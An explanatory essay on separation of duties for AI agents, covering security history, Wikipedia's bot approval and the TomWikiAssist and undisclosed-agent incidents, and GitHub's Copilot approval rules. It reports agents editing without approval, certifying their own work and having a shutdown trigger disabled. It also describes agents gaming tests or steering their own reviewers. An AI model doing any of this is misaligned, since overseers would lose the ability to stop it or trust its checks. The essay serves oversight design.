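# Separation of duties for AI systems: rules that stop them from certifying their own outputs

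## What separation of duties means and what it is meant to prevent

Separation of duties is a rule that no single party may both produce a piece of work and approve it. Accountants relied on it long before computers existed, and security engineers adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s. Programmers and wiki editors now apply it to automated accounts, including AI agents. These agents are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks and can act on outside systems, for example by editing files. The rule is meant to prevent self-certification, in which the producer of an output also supplies the decisive statement that the output is correct.

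Suppose a company asks a coding agent to build a payment service, and the specification requires that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. The agent writes the code, writes and runs tests for it, fixes whatever fails, and reports that every test passes and the service is ready. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) starts from a similar workflow and uses the payment rule as one of its examples. The agent's report may well be true, but it is weak evidence for anyone deciding whether to let real money through the service.

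The agent may have misread the specification. The service attaches a key to each payment request so that it can recognise a retry. Suppose the specification ties the key to the user, but the agent ties it to the login session. The agent's tests log in once, pay, retry, and find a single transaction, so they pass. But a customer whose session expires between the two attempts pays twice. In Sion and April's notation, the agent forms a reading Ŝ of the specification S and derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass all the tests even though both are wrong about S.

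The agent may also read the line correctly, write correct code, and simply never test a retry after a fresh login. Nothing is broken yet. But the passing tests carry no evidence about that behaviour, and a later edit that breaks it will pass them too. (This is the only failure Sion and April saw in their own trials; for the others they rely on earlier research.)

The loop itself also matters, because the agent keeps working until the tests pass and stops at any program that passes. A finite list of tests covers only a small part of what users might do, so far more programs pass the tests than satisfy the specification. An agent can pass without satisfying the specification by writing code that recognises the test inputs, or by changing the tests.

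The specification may also not describe what the company needed. A separate checker who works from the same document cannot determine whether it does. Sion and April leave that judgment to a human, who approves in advance what the checker must demonstrate and decides at the end whether the evidence is enough.

### From bookkeeping to computer security

In bookkeeping, separation of duties usually means that the person who handles the cash does not keep the record of it, and the person who orders goods does not approve the invoice. Someone in either job would then need an accomplice to steal.

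In computing, the idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle, which they credit to a 1973 observation by R. Needham, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, different programs, organisations or people can hold the two keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. It matters for AI agents that Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold keys and counted accidents as well as deception among the threats. They also warned against treating any of the eight principles as absolute, and saw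 a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to examine the design more closely.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security. They argued that military systems mostly protect secrets, while businesses are more concerned about someone falsifying the books. In their model, users may change important data only through programs that someone has certified to keep the data consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping forces every entry to balance. The model also divides an operation among several people. For a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment, so a false entry by any one of them won't match the rest. The computer holds a list of which user may run which program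 on which data, and nobody who can certify a program may run it. The National Bureau of Standards, the predecessor of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-sponsored a workshop in response that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes it as groundwork for a model of information integrity.

The rule's current official wording is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to set access rights to match. NIST explains that the control addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and helps reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For instance,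 the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. NIST adds that a violation can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. This is easy to forget when an agent has separate credentials for the code and the test server.

The catalogue's latest release, in August 2025, did not change AC-5, which still refers to individuals. NIST is working on adapting the catalogue to AI, which a September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to call "super intelligence". The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single agents and multi-agent systems among the planned uses, but both were still proposals as of October 2026.

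### Fraud and honest error

AC-5 is mainly about malice, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder also considered accidents. No single kind of separation deals with both.

To guard against fraud, the approver must be able to refuse and must gain nothing from approving. The approver doesn't need to be smarter than the author or trained differently. A second clerk with the same training and handbook is enough, because a thief would then have to recruit that clerk. Much of the benefit comes from deterrence, since a would-be thief knows that someone else will check the work and be held accountable for approving it.

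AI approvers weaken accountability. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who approves a change can face questions and sanctions and has professional and legal duties, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the people who build the surrounding system assign that responsibility to someone. It can be just as hard to identify who wrote the change. Dykstra describes how a person may request a code change, which a model writes and an editing assistant alters before it goes through automated tests, a review and release. So one has to establish who the author and approver are before asking whether they are separate. Two accounts held by different people can deter fraud, but if one person or agent controls both, the duties are not separated.

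The identically trained clerk is close to useless against honest error. If both clerks learned the same wrong tax rate, both will approve work that uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that an author gets 10 of every 100 changes wrong. If a checker misses one mistake in ten, and those misses are unrelated to which mistakes the author makes, about 1 wrong change gets through. If the checker goes wrong on exactly the same items as the author, all 10 get through, and the approval makes them look safer than they did before the check.

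Correlated errors are mistakes that two parties make on the same items more often than they would by chance. People make them as well as AI systems. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately by different people to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since two copies of one model share all their training and models from rival companies share much of it. Experiments on AI reviewers have begun to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

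A separation of duties that helps an honest author catch errors can still do little to stop a dishonest one from committing fraud. For example, a reviewer whose training differs greatly from the author's may be very good at spotting mistakes. But if it runs only when the author calls it, the author can skip the review, repeat it until the reviewer approves the work, or leave awkward findings out of the summary.

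### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have had to be precise about this for decades. Their reference is Standard 1012 of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. It covers how to determine whether a product conforms to its requirements (verification) and meets its users' needs (validation). IEEE (2025) published the current edition that August, replacing one from 2016. The standard sets different requirements for different integrity levels, so those for a minor tool are less strict than those for a flight controller.

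When the risks are high enough to need an outside checker, the standard's definition requires an organisation "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer. *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, from Malaysia's digital-government department (JDN), reproduces this wording. NASA uses the same three criteria for its own critical software. In a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's flight software, the US National Academies called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of this kind of checking, and explained it as the checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint.

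Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. For AI systems, Sion and April translate this into a separate context and possibly a separate model. Context is everything the model has in front of it while it works. The checker should not see the author's conversation, reasoning or tests, because a checker that starts from the author's explanation is likely to adopt the author's interpretation, Ŝ in the payment example. Sion and April also have the checker write its tests from the specification and freeze them before it sees any code. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether a different model adds anything to a fresh context.

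In a human organisation, managerial independence means that checkers control what they examine and how, and report to someone other than the development manager. For AI systems, the equivalent is that the author's process must not start, configure or stop the checker. A common arrangement fails this test because the lead agent that writes the code also launches a "reviewer" sub-agent, writes its instructions and passes on its result. Even with a clean context, the reviewer may check only what the lead agent asked it to check.

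Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. The National Academies warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers into cutting independent checks just when large changes call for more of them. An AI checker has no salary, so Sion and April speak of incentive independence, which means that the checker's objective must not depend on the author's success. A checker rewarded whenever the tests pass has the same incentive as the author. The incentives of the people in charge also matter. A team that tries several AI reviewers and keeps the one that delays the fewest changes has selected for leniency, regardless of the reviewer's instructions.

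Technical independence is the main protection against honest error, and the other two kinds mainly protect against dishonesty. Real arrangements often have one kind without the others, so calling an AI reviewer "independent" conveys little by itself. Sion and April also require that the checker may demonstrate a defect but not repair it. A checker that fixes the code becomes a second author, and somebody else then has to check the fixes.

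### What exactly gets approved

Most of the terms used below come from code review. Programmers keep a shared version of their code in a repository. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to that code that others can review, and merging it means accepting the changes into the shared version. A gate is a step that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. A required check is an automated test run that must succeed before a merge. Usually a continuous integration (CI) system, a service that runs tests whenever someone proposes a change, performs this check. Hosting services such as GitHub let a project set up these gates in its settings.

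The approver at a gate may be deciding different kinds of questions. Sometimes the question is whether a particular account or agent may work there at all. This approval takes little effort because it happens once, but it covers thousands of later actions that the approver has not seen. It can also become outdated if somebody swaps the model behind the account.

A narrower decision is to approve one type of task. A project might let an agent correct spelling or update the version numbers of outside software, and nothing else. Clark and Wilson's list of users, programs and data works at this level. The approver relies on the task being predictable, and must either trust the agent to stay within it or have software that enforces the limit.

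The decision can also be about a single change, as when someone reviews a pull request. The reviewer looks at that particular work, but may not look closely, especially when agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

The last of these is the single claim, a statement that is true or false regardless of which change introduced it. The payment rule and a sentence in an encyclopedia are both claims. Sion and April build their scheme around claims. Before any code is written, a human approves a list that breaks each requirement into statements that evidence could refute, such as "An expired token is rejected", and specifies the kind of evidence each statement needs. The final report marks every requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and by design has no overall score.

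Approval at one of these levels does not imply approval at the next. An administrator who admits an agent has not reviewed its edits. A reviewer who merges a forty-file pull request may not have checked the claim in its description that no user can read another user's documents. Six months later, that claim may be the only part of the pull request anyone reads.

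## Wikipedia: approving bots before they edit

Anyone can edit most pages of the English Wikipedia without asking, and other volunteers look at the changes afterwards. But anyone who wants to run a bot needs permission first. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, requires this because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunctioning or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

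### From request to flag

Suppose an editor has written a program that removes nonexistent categories from articles. The editor starts by creating a separate account for it, usually with a name ending in "Bot", so that anyone reading a page's history can tell that a program made the edit. The bot's user page must identify the operator's account, which can be pseudonymous, so that other editors have someone to complain to. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage.

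The operator then files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will assist it. The request should link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Applicants should be editors in good standing who have experience with the kind of work they want to automate.

Other editors can now comment and ask questions. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers who have written and run bots, handles the requests. A member typically authorises a short trial and sets its length. During the trial, the operator has to review the bot's edits and fix its mistakes, while the group and anyone else interested can comment on the results. The operator is therefore mainly responsible for checking the trial edits, but someone else judges whether the trial went well.

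To approve the task, the group must be satisfied that the bot is harmless and useful, follows policy, and has consensus for what it does. *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots* (Dalgali and Crowston, 2020) examined the project pages of 100 bots and found that approval was related to a bot's usefulness and to whether it ran automatically or manually. The group can also skip the trial and grant what Wikipedians call a speedy approval if the task is simple and uncontroversial, especially when it trusts the operator.

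After an approval, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can grant certain user rights) gives the account the "bot" flag. The flag lifts some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. The process is stricter for bots with administrator powers. Their operators must already be administrators, a wider discussion must come before the request, and the bureaucrat must confirm that there is enough support.

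Any administrator can later block a bot that runs without approval or breaks its terms. The operator, the group, the bureaucrat and the administrator therefore each have a different power. But the flag covers the whole account, so a bot that already has it needs only the group's approval, and no action by the bureaucrat, for each new task.

### Who approves the approvers

Members of the group run their own bots, which also need approval, and the policy has no rule against members deciding on their own bots. Its closest provision requires an "uninvolved" bureaucrat to close the discussion of each candidate for membership in the group.

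Editors seem to expect members of the approvals group to stand aside from decisions about their own bots. In March 2008, an editor asked on Wikipedia's bot approval requests talk page how to get one task of a controversial bot re-examined (*Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, 2008). The bot's operator, who belonged to the group, replied with instructions, and the editor objected that the operator should have recused himself. Another member defended the operator's right to comment, but added, "I would expect him not to decide the outcome of the discussion". Because the group archives its requests in public, a member who approved their own bot would risk being caught, but this is a deterrent only if somebody checks the archive.

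The group's best-documented early failure concerned how people became members. *Bot approvals group, checkuser nominations briefly held on RfA* (2008), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, traces the group back to March 2006, when it had seven members. New members joined mainly through nominations on the group's own talk page, and critics complained that the wider community had too little say. In May 2007, one critic proposed deleting the group.

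Wikipedia then tried open membership. Anyone could join if they had programming experience, had written or run bots, and understood the bot policy and the group's role. The experiment ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member speedily approved a bot that did not follow the policy. The Signpost does not say who operated the bot. Even if the approver did not operate it, they had vouched for their own fitness to approve bots, and the speedy approval skipped the trial run that might have exposed the problem.

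In April 2008 editors moved nominations for the group to the page where the community considers new administrators, and someone suggested that every existing member seek reconfirmation within six months. Four members had already passed when the Signpost reported this, although nearly 90% of commenters in a straw poll disliked using that page. The later policy returns nominations to the group's talk page, but candidates must advertise the discussion on four other pages and wait seven days for the bureaucrat's decision.

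The March 2008 argument had also shown that the group had no written procedure for withdrawing an approval. One member complained that editors rarely commented on a request and objected only once the bot was running. He proposed a further trial of about a month, with every edit linking to the open request. Others thought the extra work would backfire. One operator was already inclined to run bots and pretend that the group didn't exist, and another editor pointed out that the system relied on established operators complying voluntarily.

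That year's rewrite of Wikipedia's bot policy gave both sides something. The [policy's](https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Wikipedia:Bot_policy) talk page, in *Bot policy/Archive 22*, lists the changes, including an "entirely new section" on appeals and re-examination, and a month-long trial for tasks that lacked widespread acceptance or where the group wanted more feedback. The re-examination process is still in the 2024 text.

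### One approval, thousands of edits

Once the group approves a task, nobody has to approve the individual edits. The operator may make small adjustments, but a bot approved to remove deleted categories needs a new approval before it starts removing deleted files. The policy's normal speed limit is twenty edits a minute. At that speed, a bot would finish a 50-edit trial, the size mentioned in the 2008 discussion, in two and a half minutes.

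The policy reduces the risk of relying on a trial by keeping most bots to tasks that need little judgment, where later edits will resemble the ones in the trial. Unsupervised bots should not make "context-sensitive changes that would normally require human attention". This restriction covers even spelling corrections, since a program can't reliably distinguish a mistake from an unusual name or an old quotation. The policy allows exceptions, for instance when the operator can show in advance that there will be no false positives, or when the community has accepted a certain error rate, as it has for bots that undo vandalism.

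Review after approval depends on somebody noticing a problem. The default list of recent changes omits edits by flagged bots. The flag also seems to make bot edits less noticeable on watchlists, which show editors changes to pages they follow, since under the policy unflagged bots should edit more slowly because their edits are visible there. Flagged bots' edits remain in each page's history, and any editor can revert them.

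An editor who finds a bad edit by a bot is supposed to contact its operator, who must respond to questions as a condition of running the bot. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. If the button doesn't work or there isn't one, the editor can ask an administrator to block the bot. After a re-examination on the bots noticeboard, the group can revoke the bot's approval, remove its flag or impose new conditions, but it has no authority over operators themselves.

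This approval process suits a program that repeats the same mistake. If someone spots the bot deleting a valid category, the operator can find the faulty rule and undo every edit it caused. An agent that writes prose can make a different mistake in each article, and a reader may have to open the cited source to find it. A good trial would therefore be much weaker evidence of what such an agent will do next.

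### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new articles. *TomWikiAssist* (2026), from The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes the account as an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and run through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. Its operator had not obtained approval for it.

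Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged the account on 6 March. According to the news site ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the agent, which immediately replied that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, another volunteer, then blocked it for breaking the rule against unapproved bots. The articles also broke Wikipedia's existing guideline against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch, a rule that Willison (2025) dates to 24 November 2025.

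The agent had written on its user page that it took responsibility for "verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". This is a clear case of self-certification, whereas the bot policy puts that responsibility on the operator.

An editor also tried to stop the agent directly by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went silent. Some days later, after Lebleu had asked about its purpose, the agent resumed posting on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in the public record of the code that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. The policy encourages operators to let other people switch their bots off, but this operator had apparently removed the only way outsiders could do so.

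The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and asked any uninvolved editor to take it to the administrators' noticeboard. Wikipedia withdrew the agent's access to the talk page as well.

Bryan Jacobs, the operator, called the ban an "overreaction", according to Gizmodo. He objected to the use of the stop string and to the editors' attempts to find out who was running the agent. On its own blog, the agent protested that its edits cited verifiable sources and that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent's posts accepted the block as fair but described the process as uncivil and abrupt. These posts are hard to count as a second opinion, because Jacobs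 admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

The complaint about editors looking for the operator is weak, since the policy requires every bot to identify its operator's account. Their handling of his real name was more questionable, because Wikipedia's privacy rules may protect it even though the agent had volunteered it. The point about sources deserves more attention. The Wikipedian considered the article on Long Bets a competent summary, and some of the other edits may have been fine too. But the agent was blocked for running without permission. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, without which "you can get in trouble even if your driving skills are fine".

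Even if Jacobs had applied, approval was unlikely. The policy restricts even unsupervised spelling correction, and this agent picks its own subjects and writes whole articles about them. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, said in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that Wikipedia wouldn't allow AI to make edits itself, because "you can't really trust it enough". He did think that agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, which would leave the writing and the decision with people.

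### The rule of 20 March 2026

Two weeks after editors flagged TomWikiAssist, Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Quartz. The agent probably had less to do with this than the timing suggests. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* says that it was not the reason for the change, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that reports about language models had been piling up for months and "editors were being overwhelmed". Lebleu, who blocked the agent and proposed the rule, did have agents in mind. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using the same model.

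The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some after human review, if the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language, if they know that language well enough. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models initially allowed "refinements" under the first exception, but the version quoted a week later in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits". That version also warns that a model can change the meaning of a passage so that the cited sources no longer support it.

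In both cases, a person decides whether to use what the model suggests. That person is also writing the article or translation, so no second editor has to agree before the text appears. The safeguard is the writer's ability to judge the result, which is why the translation exception requires knowing the source language.

David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the rule's spirit but did not find it strict enough.

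### Agents that do not declare themselves

The approval procedure begins when an operator asks for permission, but Wikipedia's software doesn't require this, and an account without the bot flag can still edit. Among other privileges, the flag hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. An undeclared agent's edits stay on that list, so volunteers may well look at them more closely than at those of an approved bot.

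The policy's definition of automated editing covers agents working at any speed, and administrators can block unapproved ones on sight, but someone has to recognise them first. Older bots could often be spotted because they edited very fast, but TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was editing a range of articles, ignoring warnings and connecting through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Wikipedia blocked that account too. Editors had found it by its writing and behaviour, so an agent that writes better and responds politely to warnings would be harder to find.

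In the discussion that The Wikipedian describes, one editor argued that it makes no practical difference whether an account is an agent or a person pretending to be one. Similarly, when edits are disputed, the bot policy requires large-scale editing to stop if it goes against consensus or contains errors that an attentive person would not make, regardless of whether a person or a program is responsible. Editors can therefore stop bad edits without proving where they came from, but the rule doesn't cover an agent whose mistakes look like the ordinary mistakes of a careful editor.

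The March rule runs into the same difficulty because it forbids text based on how someone produced it. Quartz reports that the rule also cautions editors against acting on writing style alone, which protects people who write like a chatbot but slows enforcement. Under Wikipedia's June 2026 page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors who have determined that a user has a history of AI use may revert that user's changes to existing pages without reviewing each one. They may also propose a special deletion process for pages where the user was the only significant contributor. This will presumably remove some good edits too, but it spares volunteers from checking by hand everything that a machine produced in seconds.

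In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published the results of an investigation into agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the agents had made edits without the disclosure and community approval that bots need. Muncaster (2026) writes in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that some were test edits in areas that readers do not see, while others changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently to misuse it. The English Wikipedia allows operators a few test edits in a sandbox without approval, so the tool edits are more serious. The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised data or used its sites to coordinate. OpenAI did not respond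 to Greig's request for comment.

The foundation started looking only after it had read reports of similar behaviour elsewhere. Its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, said that the activity had been difficult to investigate and attribute, even though the foundation has its own security team and access to its server records. A volunteer deciding whether to revert a paragraph has much less information. The foundation now wants AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so that sites can choose how the agents use their services. Wikipedia's bot policy has always asked operators for something similar, but the foundation can't rely on every operator to come forward, so it is asking the companies as well.

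## GitHub: required reviews and the rules for its own coding agent

GitHub, Microsoft's code hosting service, lets a project require approval for every change, whereas Wikipedia approves a bot's task once. GitHub also offers two AI tools under the name Copilot, an agent that writes code and a reviewer that comments on it. It has therefore had to decide how rules made for people apply to its own software.

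### How a required approval works

Suppose Ana wants to change the checkout page of an online shop. An administrator has protected the main branch, the shared version of the code, so Ana makes her changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request to merge them. GitHub won't merge it until a set number of colleagues with write access have approved it. Ana can't be one of them because, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

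This leaves some gaps that a project can close with optional settings described in GitHub's *About protected branches*. If Ben approves on Monday and Ana adds more code on Tuesday, his approval also covers code he has never seen. A project can have GitHub record exactly which changes Ben approved and dismiss his approval if the set of changes later differs.

Ben can also add code to Ana's branch himself. Ana is still the author of the pull request, so the ban on self-approval doesn't stop Ben from approving his own lines. Another setting therefore requires the most recent push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. Earlier approvals stay valid under this setting, which saves work on long reviews. But GitHub considers it safer to dismiss them if a project is worried about unapproved code ending up in an approved pull request.

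A project can also name code owners for parts of its code and require their approval for any change to those parts. If the payments team owns the payment code, a change to that code can't be merged without the team's approval, even if other colleagues have approved it.

Administrators can merge without any approval unless the project has extended these rules to them. If a reviewer asks for changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss that review, unless the project has restricted who may do so.

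### The two-person rule in general form

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for judging how well a software producer guards against tampering. Its *Source* requirements have four levels. The highest, which GitHub's settings can only approximate, requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, and approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another.

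SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't count as one of the two people required by its two-person rule. SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, and gives as an example Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates the outside software a project uses. But a robot only qualifies if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or its code.

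SLSA's contributors had put off the two-person rule because they couldn't agree on it. SLSA (2025) explains that companies often turn on two-person reviews early, while small projects can find them very difficult. The contributors revived the rule because they considered it the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code, and they made it the top level so that a project with a single maintainer could still reach the lower three. If that maintainer used an AI reviewer as the second person, the project would still have only one person under SLSA's definition.

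### Why the person who asked counts as an author

Developers can assign tasks to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent. The agent writes code on a branch, the only one it can push to, and opens a draft pull request. In April 2026, GitHub said that the agent could not approve or merge a pull request or mark its own as ready for review, and that a human had to review and merge its work.

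If Ana gives Copilot the task, Copilot is the author of the pull request. Under the ordinary rule, Ana could approve it, and the code would reach the main branch without anyone else's agreement. GitHub prevents this by not counting her approval. If a project requires approvals, they must come from "another reviewer", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The restriction was already in place in July 2025, when the agent was in preview. GitHub says the restriction maintains the controls people expect from required approvals, and Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* adds that it ensures an independent review.

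Ana may not have written any of the code, but she chose the task, described the result she wanted, and can steer the agent with comments or push her own changes to its branch. If she misunderstood what the checkout page should do, she could put the mistake in her request and then approve code that reproduces it. If she were dishonest, the agent would be a second account that follows her instructions. So it makes sense to treat her as an author, to protect against both error and fraud. The drawback is that Ana may understand the task better than anyone else available. But she can still review the code, and as GitHub explained in May 2026, she can submit an approval, though it won't count toward the required number.

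GitHub had faced a simpler version of this problem in 2022. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs a project's workflows, which are scripted jobs such as tests. A workflow could also approve pull requests, so a user could use one to supply the approval that a colleague was supposed to give. On 14 January, GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but still counted these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to cover opening pull requests, probably because the person behind a workflow is not the author of a pull request it opens and can therefore approve it, just as Ana otherwise could with Copilot.

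GitHub treats the requester as an author in other ways too. Copilot's commits (the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request) name the requester as co-author, according to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents. Since June 2026, a search for Ana's pull requests has also returned those Copilot opened for her, as announced in GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026).

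The restriction has no effect in a project that requires no approvals, so Ana can be the only human who reviews Copilot's work before she merges it. GitHub describes the restriction only for the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. It doesn't say whether Ben's approval counts if he later tells the agent what to change, even though the resulting commits name him as co-author. GitHub can enforce the restriction because it runs the agent and knows who gave it the task. If Ana ran some other agent through a separate account, GitHub might treat the two accounts as unrelated users.

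### What GitHub loosened in 2026

On 13 March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators turn off a restriction on running the Copilot coding agent's code. Until then, workflows ran on Copilot's changes only after a person with write access clicked a button to allow it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares this to how outside contributors to open-source projects are treated. The approval step protects passwords and other secrets that workflows may have access to, but it also delays the test results that the agent and its user need.

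This does not remove the approval needed to merge. But GitHub warns that without the button, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. It also tells people to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds the workflow files. Those files can define the tests that a project requires before merging, so a pull request can change both the code and how the project tests it.

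The next change, on 27 August, made it easier for Copilot's reviewer to examine what Copilot's agent had written. Previously, the agent's pull requests got only a limited automatic review, and those by other bots got none because there was no licensed account to charge. GitHub now lets organisations pay for these reviews directly and gives the agent's pull requests a full review. It also dropped the reviewer's limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

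Copilot's reviews were only advice until 1 September, when GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that they could count toward the required number of approvals. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't affect merging. If administrators turn approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts. The feature is still in public preview.

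Copilot's approvals are off by default, and a company can keep them off in all its repositories. If they are on, a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so a project could let it approve changes to documentation but not to the payment code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and GitHub doesn't mention a setting for this, whereas a project has to turn on the setting that cancels human approvals.

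GitHub says that a Copilot approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". In a project that requires one approval, Ana could therefore write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person looking at it. But on the same page, GitHub recommends supplementing Copilot's feedback with a human review. Copilot also skips some files when it reviews, including those that list the outside software a project depends on. GitHub doesn't explain what an approval means for a pull request that contains such files, so it would be sensible for administrators to leave them off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

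GitHub published figures on how much Copilot's reviews catch in a post of 30 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). At the default setting, 75% of the problems Copilot reported were real, and it found an estimated 61% of the real problems. The most expensive setting found 67%, at a median cost of $7.90 per review. GitHub estimated the 61% and 67% by comparing Copilot's findings with those of other agents and people, so both are probably too high because they leave out bugs that nobody noticed. The figures cover Copilot's comments, and GitHub gave none for how often it approves a change that it shouldn't.

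The same post shows why repeated reviews can help or hurt. GitHub gives the example of a reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug. Three independent reviews with pooled findings catch it 94% of the time, because only one has to notice it. But suppose Ana pushes a small unrelated fix after each review and asks for another, and the reviewer approves whenever it misses the bug. The chance of at least one approval in three attempts is then 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, even if Ana isn't trying to get a bad change through.

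### Whether Copilot can approve Copilot's work

GitHub does not say, either in the September announcement or in its documentation on Copilot's reviews, whether a Copilot approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote.

There are reasons to think that Copilot's reviewer shouldn't be able to approve the coding agent's pull requests. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and the coding agent cannot approve any. Microsoft's training material also says that the agent's pull requests need human approval. But GitHub says the reviewer is a separate product with its own account name, so a rule about the agent's account doesn't necessarily apply to it. GitHub's April statement that a human must review the agent's work predates Copilot approvals, and its instructions for reviewing that work call only for "another reviewer". Its page on the reviewer explains who is billed when Copilot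 reviews the agent's pull requests, but its description of approvals makes no exception for them.

If these approvals do count, Ana could ask for a change, have Copilot write and approve it, and then merge it herself, even though her own approval would not count. The rule against counting the requester's approval would then no longer guarantee that a second person looks at the change.

Copilot's approval would also add less evidence than it appears to. By default, the agent gets what GitHub calls a second opinion from the Copilot reviewer before finishing, and tries to fix any problems the review finds. The formal review would then examine code the agent had already revised in response to the same reviewer. It might catch something new, since its results vary between runs, but it could easily miss the same problems again.

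Until GitHub clarifies this, a project can test the combination in an empty repository or require two approvals. Even if Copilot's approval counts as one of the two, the other must come from someone other than Copilot or the requester.

### Who writes the reviewer's instructions

Developers can tell Copilot's reviewer what to look for by adding instruction files to a project's repository. Some files apply only to Copilot, and some only to certain folders. Since June 2026, the reviewer has also read AGENTS.md, a file of rules that a project can share among different AI agents (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's examples of instructions include applying a security checklist and avoiding a confusing style of code.

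When a pull request changes one of these files, Copilot reads the version on the branch under review rather than the one on the target branch. GitHub gives the sensible reason that people can then test new instructions in the same pull request before merging them.

But it also means the author of a change can edit the guidance for reviewing it. This conflicts with managerial independence, which requires that checkers, not the people whose work they check, decide what to examine and how. The conflict mattered less when Copilot could only comment, because a human reviewer still decided whether to approve. Now that Copilot's approval can satisfy the review requirement by itself, the instructions can affect whether that requirement is met. They also make it hard to see how Copilot could qualify as one of SLSA's trusted robots. SLSA's condition is about a robot's identity and code, but written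 instructions partly determine what a language model does, as code does in an ordinary program.

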